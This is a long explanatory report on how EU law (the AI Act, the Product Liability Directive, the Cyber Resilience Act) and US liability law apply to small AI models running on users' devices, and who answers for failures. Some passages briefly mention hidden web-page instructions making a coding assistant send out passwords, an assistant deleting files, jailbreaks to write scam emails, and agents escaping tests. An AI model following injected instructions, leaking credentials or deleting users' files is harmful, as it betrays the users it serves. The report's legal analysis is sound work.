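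Builders of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form software can detect. Those with a product on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. Mayer Brown mentions an exemption for strictly technical material that only a few professionals within one company will see, which might cover some uses of a coding assistant. The Act itself also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

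Marking works offline because the program can add the mark as it generates the output. But a user who controls the laptop may be able to switch marking off, and copying the text into an email leaves behind any hidden label attached to the file. The fake bank email may therefore reach customers with no sign that a model wrote it. The Act has no specific rule against writing such an email, so the authorities would have to rely on the law against fraud.

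### When a product becomes high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk through its use or through the product it belongs to. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A homework app that explains fractions would normally not be on the list, but one that a school uses to grade pupils would be. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A health app that only explains what a medicine is for might not be high-risk, but one that calculates doses might count as a medical device that needs such an assessment.

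The July 2026 amendments narrowed the second route. A feature that only assists users or makes a product more convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Builders have some control over whether their product is classified as high-risk, because that depends on the purpose they describe in their instructions and advertising. But Mayer Brown reports that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, a product counts as high-risk if its builder presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not rule out high-risk uses. The maker of a general chat program for laptops would therefore have good reason to exclude uses such as ranking job applicants. Under the draft, a recruiting tool can qualify as merely preparatory if it points the recruiter to relevant information, but not if it recommends a candidate.

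For a high-risk system, the provider has to manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties cover the product as shipped, so the builder of a recruitment tool would have to test the final model file for errors and bias, regardless of how much compute fine-tuning used.

Responsibility can also move to a customer. For example, if a recruitment agency sets up a general chat program to rank applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, and the program's maker stops being the provider of that system. Under the European Union's amendments, the maker must then give the agency technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The maker doesn't have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the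 program into a high-risk system. The agency would then have to meet the requirements without the maker's help or choose another product.

The amended article also requires the builder of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical help the builder needs, and breaches of this duty can now lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Google might therefore need an agreement with every company that builds Gemma 4 into a high-risk product, although it has no list of the people who download the model. For a model trained with close to 10^23 operations, the compute estimate could determine whether it counts as general-purpose, and so whether its developer needs an agreement.

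The high-risk rules are lenient on products already on the market. A recruitment tool that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. If its builder intends it for public authorities, however, the provider and deployers have until August 2030 to comply. Later copies of the same version are treated the same way. The Act does not specify whether replacing the model inside a product is a significant change. If it is, a builder might keep shipping an old model with known weaknesses to avoid the high-risk rules.

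### Logs and monitoring on a device

Several duties for high-risk systems are easier to meet when a company runs the model on its own servers.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Difficulty with a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Recording events (Article 12) | The system must be able to keep logs automatically | Small, because the program can store them on the device |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The builder may control none, and a user may delete them |
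| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider actively collects and analyses data on how the system performs | The builder sees nothing unless customers or devices send data |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | The provider reports within 15 days of learning of an incident, or sooner in the gravest cases | The builder may never learn of it |
| Correcting faults (Article 20) | The provider corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls a faulty system | Copies that stay offline keep running |

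How easily a provider can monitor an AI system that runs locally depends on who controls the device. A company that gives its recruiters a local tool on work laptops can collect the logs centrally and report problems to the provider. As a deployer, the company must also monitor the system and warn the provider of serious risks. Patients who use a health app on their own phones have no such duty, so if the app is high-risk, its provider must find another way to learn how it performs.

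The Act requires companies to keep only the logs under their control, so a builder that never receives any logs has none to keep. The monitoring duty is harder to avoid, because the provider must collect data "actively and systematically". Sending every conversation to the builder would easily meet this duty but would sacrifice users' privacy. A regulator might decide that a report button and anonymous totals are not enough for a product that advises on drug doses. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be a good place to explain what a builder without access to conversations should do.

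### The new bans and missing safeguards

Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Most small language models produce only text, so the bans mainly concern local image, video and voice generators. Still, they are the part of the Act that most clearly addresses whether a provider breaks the law by leaving out safeguards.

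Missing safeguards are not enough on their own. Under the European Union's new wording, a provider breaches the bans in either of two situations:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

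An app that its maker advertises for undressing people in photographs without their consent falls under the first, whatever filters it has. A photo editor with a local image model falls under the second if anyone can get such pictures by typing a request and nothing reliably stops them. An unfiltered image model that draws only simple icons falls under neither, because it cannot produce realistic pictures of anyone.

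The introduction to the European Union's amending regulation lists refusal training, output filters, cleaned training data and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. Providers must also plan for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. A filter that users can turn off in a settings menu would probably fail this test, since changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification.

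Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Training a model to produce banned images takes some skill, which suggests a significant modification. But once someone publishes an adapter that does this, anyone can download and add it in a few minutes. Neither the article nor the introduction makes clear whether adding one still counts as a significant modification. If it does not, the provider of an open image generator might have to defend against adapters that strangers make after release.

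Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or hear about. According to the introduction, a company running a web service can do more than one that has released open-source software, so providers need only take measures that are reasonable given how they distribute the system. The provider of a local product might send out an update with a better filter, while the provider of an open release might only be able to publish a corrected version and a warning.

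These bans apply to AI systems, and the Act treats weights alone as a model until someone adds other components, such as an interface. A person who uploads an altered image model without a program to run it could therefore argue that the bans do not apply. A regulator could reply that a repository with instructions and ready-made settings is a usable system. This question is not yet resolved, though criminal law may apply to the uploader either way.

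A deployer breaches the bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues does not breach them, even if the generator once produces a banned image by accident. For a large company, fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who falls outside the Act

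People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. Someone who uses AI to make intimate pictures of a neighbour on a home computer may be committing a crime, but the Act's ban targets professional users and the companies that supply such tools.

Hobbyists who share models may also fall outside the Act. Under the Act, placing a model on the market involves supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. A volunteer who uploads quantized files probably does not meet that description, while a company that does so to attract customers probably does. It is less certain whether a volunteer who accepts donations would meet it.

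The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules. The maker of a free and open-source chat program would therefore have to tell users that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, but would have few other duties.

Someone who has suffered harm may be able to claim compensation even where the Act has a gap, because those claims depend on liability law. The Act provides for fines and corrective orders.

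## Liability and product-security law in the EU and the United States

If a health app on a phone recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine, an injured patient needs liability law to recover their hospital costs, because fining the app's maker under the AI Act doesn't compensate them. The EU has just rewritten its liability law to cover software. For products marketed from 9 December 2026, a person injured by a defective app can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The United States has no such statute, and its courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

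### Strict liability for software

Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has applied this rule to physical goods since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends the rule to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a server or on the user's device. Free products count if a company supplies them in the course of business, so Google can be liable for Chrome. According to the law firm Freshfields in *A New Landscape for EU Product Liability and Compliance* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026), a company that is the provider of an AI system under the AI Act will typically be its manufacturer under the directive.

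A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, so the builder of a homework app has to account for how children are likely to use it. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice under the chat box that AI makes mistakes would not excuse an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must also consider its failure to do so. A company that sells a guard model could therefore face claims over harmful answers the guard missed. But the public can hardly expect a guard to catch everything, and no court has decided what miss rate is acceptable.

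The directive does not treat information as a product, which also complicates claims over bad advice. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The builder of a health app could argue that a wrong dose on a screen is no different. The patient could reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's words, while the app itself produced the dose. The patient seems to have the better argument, since the new directive names AI systems as products that can cause damage when they run, but no court has yet applied it.

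### Which losses count

The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What goes wrong | Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A health app recommends an overdose | Injury, medical costs and lost income | Yes |
| A chat app worsens a user's depression | Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| A coding assistant deletes family photos | Private data | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
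| A coding assistant deletes work files | Professional data | No |
| A model writes the fake bank email | The customers' money | No, because this is purely financial loss |
| A recruitment tool rejects people for their ethnicity | Discrimination | No |
| An app leaks a private conversation | Loss of privacy | No |

Data that someone uses partly for work is excluded too, although a laptop used for both work and private life is not. A freelance programmer could therefore claim for a laptop that a faulty assistant had damaged, but not for the client files on it.

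The old rules also had a €500 threshold for property damage and allowed caps on compensation for injuries. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that the EU has removed both, which makes small claims more practical, especially when a consumer organisation brings many together.

The exclusions matter a great deal for small models because fraud, biased decisions and lost work are among the more likely harms from a three-billion-parameter model. People who suffer these harms must rely on other laws. The bank's customers could still sue the fraudster, or bring a claim under national negligence law, where they would have to prove that someone in the model's supply chain was at fault.

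### How an injured person can prove a defect

Patients rarely know how an app works, so the directive helps them get evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For a local app, this might include safety tests of the shipped file, the fine-tuning data and other users' reports of the same fault. The company can also ask for disclosure, so the patient may have to hand over the chat history, which may exist only on their phone.

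A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely and doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the patient had edited the app's standing instructions.

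The presumption about safety rules strengthens the AI Act. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that a breach of the act's mandatory safety requirements can trigger the presumption. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product that cannot record events as the law requires. The maker of a high-risk health app that skipped logging to protect users' privacy could therefore start its defence at a disadvantage. An ordinary homework app has few such requirements to breach, so its users would seldom benefit from the presumption.

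Running the model locally may make some defects easier to prove. A hosting company may have replaced its model long before a trial, while the patient's phone may still contain the exact file. An expert could run the same question through that file several hundred times and count how often the dangerous dose appeared.

### Liability while the manufacturer controls updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

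If a new version of Gemini Nano gives dangerous advice that the previous one did not, Google cannot defend itself by arguing that Chrome was safe when the user installed it. The directive does not require a company to provide updates, but the company may have to pay for damage that a necessary update would have prevented. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user carelessly declined the update, and the same could apply to a user who switched off a guard model. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the company's liability, so a builder whose defective assistant followed hidden instructions on a web page could not escape liability by blaming the page's author.

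The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights but cannot install them on users' machines. A claimant might argue that publishing a new file on Hugging Face amounts to supplying an update. The developer could respond by citing the directive's introduction, which says that liability for missing security updates should not apply where supply or installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. This defence is strong for copies people have already downloaded, but much weaker for new downloads if the developer knows about a dangerous fault and leaves the old file online.

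Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. Research has already shown that quantization and fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a builder that never tested its final file would struggle to argue that weakened refusals were undiscoverable.

### Several companies behind one app

Suppose a French start-up buys a version of Llama-3.2-3B that another company has fine-tuned on medical text. The start-up quantizes it, puts it into a health app and sells the app through a store. The app recommends an overdose, and a patient is injured.

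| Party | Why it might be liable | Its most likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up | It is the manufacturer of the app, including the model inside | The patient had altered the app |
| The fine-tuning company | It made the component, and may have substantially modified Meta's model | The fault lies in a part it did not change |
| Meta | It made the original model | The model was safe before others changed it, or the app's design caused the fault |
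| The app store | It looks like the supplier and cannot name a liable company in the EU within a month of being asked | It names the start-up |

The patient can claim the whole amount from any liable party, and the companies can then argue about their shares. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. A downloaded model may have neither, in which case the company that built the app is the obvious one to sue.

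Someone who substantially modifies a product and markets it becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the first manufacturer's risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. This test does not depend on computing power, unlike the AI Act's test for people who modify models. A company that spends ten minutes removing a model's refusals could meet the test, although quantization that leaves behaviour almost unchanged probably would not. Removing refusals would not count as substantial, however, if the original developer had foreseen it in its risk assessment.

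Open licences also make it unclear whether a manufacturer is liable for other people's modifications. Under the directive, a modification counts as within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer authorised it, and the manufacturer can then be liable for the result. Apache 2.0 authorises anyone to modify Gemma 4, so on a literal reading, Google might be liable for a stranger's fine-tuned version. A court would probably look for approval of the particular change, since the directive's introduction says that a manufacturer does not consent to added components merely by making them technically possible or by not prohibiting them. That reasoning applies less clearly to an open licence, which expressly permits modification.

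These companies cannot limit by contract what they owe the patient, so disclaimers in model licences do not affect the patient's claim under the directive. The companies can still agree among themselves who bears the cost. The directive explicitly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses.

### Whether free weights are exempt

The directive exempts free and open-source software "developed or supplied" non-commercially. A volunteer who converts models as a hobby and publishes the files for free should be safe from claims under it. If a company builds such a file into its product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the file's defects. The company would have to pay all the compensation itself, so it has good reason to test the file before shipping it.

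It is less clear whether the exclusion covers weights that a commercial lab gives away. The terms of some releases are enough to disqualify them. Meta's request for contact information before a download of Llama 3.2 is also a problem under the directive, which treats supply in exchange for personal data as commercial unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Meta's licence also restricts use in ways that free software licences do not.

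Google has a better case that the exclusion covers Gemma 4, because it charges nothing and lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to the directive's introduction, placing free software on an open repository does not count as marketing it, unless this is done in the course of a commercial activity. A lab could also point to the word "or" in the exclusion and argue that non-commercial supply is enough, even if it developed the model as a business.

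However, the directive covers products that companies give away for business reasons, such as in a sponsoring campaign. Google encourages developers to use Gemma 4 to prototype apps that may later run on its closed Gemini Nano 4, which looks like a business reason. The introduction to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has a similar exclusion, treats an intention to earn money from other services as a sign of commercial activity. If courts borrow that idea, the directive's exclusion probably won't cover a lab that releases weights to attract customers. The German government's notes on its own bill, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*, repeat the tests about price and personal data but do not settle whether such a lab is excluded.

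A lab might also argue that weights are not a product, because the directive excludes the mere content of digital files and weights are numbers that do nothing until a program runs them. But the directive leaves "software" undefined, which, according to the Deutscher Bundestag document, keeps the term open to technical developments. Even if weights alone are not a product, the lab could still be liable in many cases, because a component can be any item, tangible or not, and its maker can be liable once a manufacturer builds it into a product.

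Whether model weights count as a product matters most when users add the model themselves. The maker of a code editor does not become responsible for a model just because the editor can connect to it or because the maker recommends certain brands. If a user loads a faulty model into such an editor, only the model's developer could be liable, and only if the weights count as a product.

### How far EU states have got

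The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which every member state had to have in force by 9 December 2026. Late in the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament then scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and passed the law that month, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

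If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may be difficult where that law limits product liability to physical goods. Someone who loses out because of the delay might have a claim against the state.

The new national laws will also differ in some respects. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and that Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions in technical cases. The directive permits countries to exclude the defence, but making the presumptions easier to use may conflict with it.

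Products marketed before 9 December stay under the old rules, which probably helps Meta with copies of Llama 3.2 that people downloaded in 2024. Gibson Dunn warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules, so a builder that replaces the model inside an existing app may not be able to rely on the date the app was first marketed.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

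Liability law provides compensation after damage occurs, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for products in advance. It covers apps and computer programs as well as devices such as baby monitors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A company that sells a code editor with a built-in model is a manufacturer under this law too.

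Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

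The reports go through one online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The time limit for reporting starts only when the manufacturer learns of the problem, so a manufacturer that can't see what happens on its users' devices may start reporting late.

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, check components from other suppliers, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that ships a product containing a small model in 2028 may have to keep that product secure until 2033, perhaps years after the model's developer has stopped releasing fixes.

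Lighter rules apply to open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A foundation that maintains a free program for running local models could be a steward, but a volunteer acting alone could not, because stewards must be organisations. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they do not face fines. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that they must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in development.

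### Whether unsafe output is a vulnerability

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that US authorities track. Neither term comes from work on language models, and applying the EU's definition to a local model gives mixed results.

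| Event | Is it a vulnerability? | Must the builder report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes a coding assistant send out passwords | Probably | Yes, with reliable evidence of a real attack |
| An attacker uses a flaw in the updater to replace the model | Yes | Yes |
| A user jailbreaks a model on their own laptop to write the fake bank email | Doubtful | No, because the owner permitted it |
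| A health app answers an ordinary question with a wrong dose | No, because nobody attacked it | No |

Someone could argue for a wider reading, because EU law defines a cyber threat to include anything that could harm the users of a computer system or "other persons". The bank's customers are other persons, so a weakness that lets a jailbreak produce scam emails might qualify as a vulnerability. Even then, the builder would not have to report jailbreaks that people carry out on their own machines. Because jailbreaks work on every small model to some extent, the wider reading might also leave manufacturers unable to meet the requirement, from December 2027, to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

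Under the narrower reading, the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover most unsafe answers. Where the act applies, a breach can also help an injured person under the Product Liability Directive by triggering a presumption that the product was defective.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims under national law easier to win. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

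On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated bringing back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

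The charger comparison is a weak argument for a new law because the Product Liability Directive now treats software much like a charger. The losses that the directive leaves out are a stronger argument. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool, or a customer who lost money to a scam, must still prove fault under national law, and the withdrawn proposal would have helped them. Kokalari's reply does not address this gap, since the AI Act provides for fines and corrections but not compensation.

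Much of the debate is about far larger systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute links the renewed calls to recent incidents in which companies' experiments caused or could have caused harm. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. A law designed around AI agents that escape during tests might do little for someone harmed by a model running on a phone.

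### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law comes mainly from state courts, so who is liable can depend on where a person is injured. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A person harmed by a health app would have a strong claim against a start-up that never checked the doses the app recommends. A claim against the developer of the underlying model would be harder, because the developer may never have heard of the app.

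Most states also have strict product liability, which usually covers three kinds of defect. Each has a fairly natural counterpart in a local model:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a quantized file that came out damaged.
- A design defect makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous. Many states ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, and an injured person might point to a 30 MB guard model.
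- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a foreseeable risk, such as the loss of refusals after fine-tuning.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and doing so made the product defective. A developer that only uploads weights has taken no part in building any particular app, so a claimant would have to show that the model itself was defective. That is difficult when the developer offered the model for general use and the app's builder chose to use it for medical advice.

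The law on altered products developed in cases about older machines, and two from New York show how it might apply to open AI models. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was injured. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, since it had sold the machine with a working gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of a foreseeable alteration.

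Safety tuning resembles those guards in some ways. If a company strips out a model's refusals and someone is hurt as a result, the developer could rely on the reasoning in *Robinson*. But the developer might still have to warn product builders that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a risk they could easily miss. The case for a warning is weaker when someone removes refusals on purpose, because that person already knows the effect. Other states may be less favorable to manufacturers than New York.

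Financial losses are hard to recover in the United States too. Courts often refuse tort claims for purely financial harm, and the model's developer could also cite the fraudster's deliberate crime as a defence against claims by the bank's customers.

### What courts have decided about software and chatbots

American courts have long separated products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable because product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book, but it suggested that software might be different.

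In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied that distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI, a hosted service that lets people talk with fictional characters. The judge allowed most of the case to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. The claim against Google as a component maker also survived, because the mother alleged that Google had played a substantial part in building its technology into the service. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegations were never tried and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

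A patient suing the maker of a local health app could use the decision to argue that missing dose checks or an untested model are faults in the app's design. The decision helps less against a developer that only published weights, because the claim against Google rested on Google's close involvement with one product.

No published decision in the EU or the United States appears to concern a model that ran on the user's own device. The well-known American suits over chatbot conversations, including the one a teenager's parents brought against OpenAI in August 2025, involve hosted services. Legislators may act before the courts settle these questions. According to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*, US lawmakers proposed several measures on AI safety over the summer and early autumn of 2026.

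### Whether state AI laws reach small models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Llama-3.2-3B took about 1.7 × 10^23, nearly 600 times less:

10^26 / (1.7 × 10^23) ≈ 590

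The stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Google and Meta exceed that, but a small model does not count as a frontier model just because a large company developed it. A small model made by pruning a frontier model may be an exception, because the law adds the computing power used for a developer's later changes to that used for the original model.

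New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar scope to California's law after amendments. The version the legislature first passed also covered some models distilled from frontier models, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That version would probably still have missed models small enough to run on a phone. For example, the 370,000 processor-hours Meta used for Llama-3.2-1B would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

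California's AB 316 applies to AI systems of any size. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the law bars this defense for the assistant's maker, the model's developer, anyone who altered the weights and any business using the assistant.

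AB 316 stops developers, fine-tuners and builders from blaming the model, but it does not create a new right to compensation. The injured person must still prove negligence, a defect or another ground for the claim. Defendants can still dispute causation, say that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else in the chain, and the law does not decide which of them should pay. For example, the developer of a local model could argue that the fine-tuner removed the model's refusals, and the fine-tuner could argue that the builder left out the guard.

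California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on the same day. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, and leaves out customer-service bots and some characters in video games. Whoever makes such a chatbot available to people in California must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
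- have a published procedure for conversations about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service;
- give users known to be minors a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These rules don't depend on where the model runs, so a company selling an offline companion app for phones would have to comply. It could build the notices and reminders into the app without a server connection. A person who only uploads a role-playing model to a repository is probably not offering a chatbot service, but someone who offers an app built on that model could be.

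From July 2027, the law requires operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This is harder for an offline app, because each device would have to send the app's maker at least a count. A count reveals far less than a conversation, but people who chose a local companion for its privacy may not expect it to report anything when they talk about suicide.

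## Who should answer for which failure

Liability law often applies to the company that sold a product, seldom to the developer that gave away the weights, and usually not to the volunteer who converted them. Some writers think everyone who could have prevented the harm should share responsibility, while others would place most of it on the model developer, the product builder or the user. Each view fits some failures much better than others.

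### Answering for one's own choices

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the decisions they were in a position to make. The argument has three steps:

1. Whether a model can cause harm depends on human choices, such as releasing it, connecting it to a database or letting it act without approval.
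2. When the weights are open, different people make these choices.
3. Each of them should answer for the choices they controlled.

Developers would then answer for testing and release, repositories for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible, not Drupal's developers. But the developers decide how to handle a reported security flaw, so they answer for publishing a fix and giving site owners a fair chance to install it. Buytaert also points to drink-driving. Governments test drivers, license bars and set safety standards for cars, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for a resulting crash even though the driver is also at fault.

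When people share responsibility for safety, each can blame someone else for a failure. Sokhansanj warns that people at each stage tend to assume that someone earlier has done the safety work or that someone later will. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing an AI system into layers and holding whoever controls a layer liable when that layer fails. This works well for an output filter or a permission setting, but less well for refusals, because the developer, a fine-tuner and a converter may all have changed the same weights. An expert with every intermediate version could run the same request through each and see where the refusal disappeared, but people often don't keep those versions.

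A court can hold more than one party responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides responsibility between developers and users of automated decision tools in certain discrimination cases, according to how much each was at fault. To do that, a court has to compare the parties, and it cannot do so by looking only at what each one controlled.

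### Comparing the cost of precautions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a rule from Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, all of them need some exposure to liability, because a party with none has too little reason to take care.

Suppose that 100 health apps use the same small model, and that bad advice from each app causes €100,000 of harm a year. These figures are invented:

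- each app's maker can prevent 80% of the harm from its own app by spending €5,000 on tests;
- the model's developer can prevent 20% of the harm from every app by spending €50,000 on better safety tuning.

The developer's €50,000 of work would prevent only €20,000 of harm in one app, but €2 million across all 100. Even if every app maker runs its tests, €2 million of harm would remain, and the developer could prevent €400,000 of it. Both should therefore act, but if only the app makers were liable, the developer would have little reason to. Nobody has real figures like these, but the example shows why a fault that affects many products is worth fixing at the source, even when each product's maker could also catch it.

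### The case for the model developer

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can undo a model's release. Before the release, the developer controls every copy. Some people therefore put the main duty on the developer, because they think it should fall on whoever has the last chance to act for everyone.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, recommends that developers judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and set stricter limits than for a hosted model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that licence terms alone do not fulfil a developer's duty, citing the alleged military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

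Some economic research also supports holding developers responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies in which developers tended to be the party that could avoid harm at the lowest cost. However, the case for developer responsibility is strongest when a model acts with little supervision or when its developer knows far more about it than the people who run it. The first condition doesn't apply to a model that completes lines of code for a programmer, who supervises it closely.

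Others can still prevent harm after a developer releases a model and loses control of the copies. When Meta released Llama-3.2-3B, it could not know which start-ups would turn the model into a health app, or what they would train it on. If developers had to pay for all the harm that followed, some might stop releasing weights, and people who need a private or offline model would lose out. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, worries about malicious use but opposes keeping models closed for that reason, and would prefer to make removing the safeguards too expensive to be worthwhile. That will be especially hard for small models, because they take less computing power to retrain.

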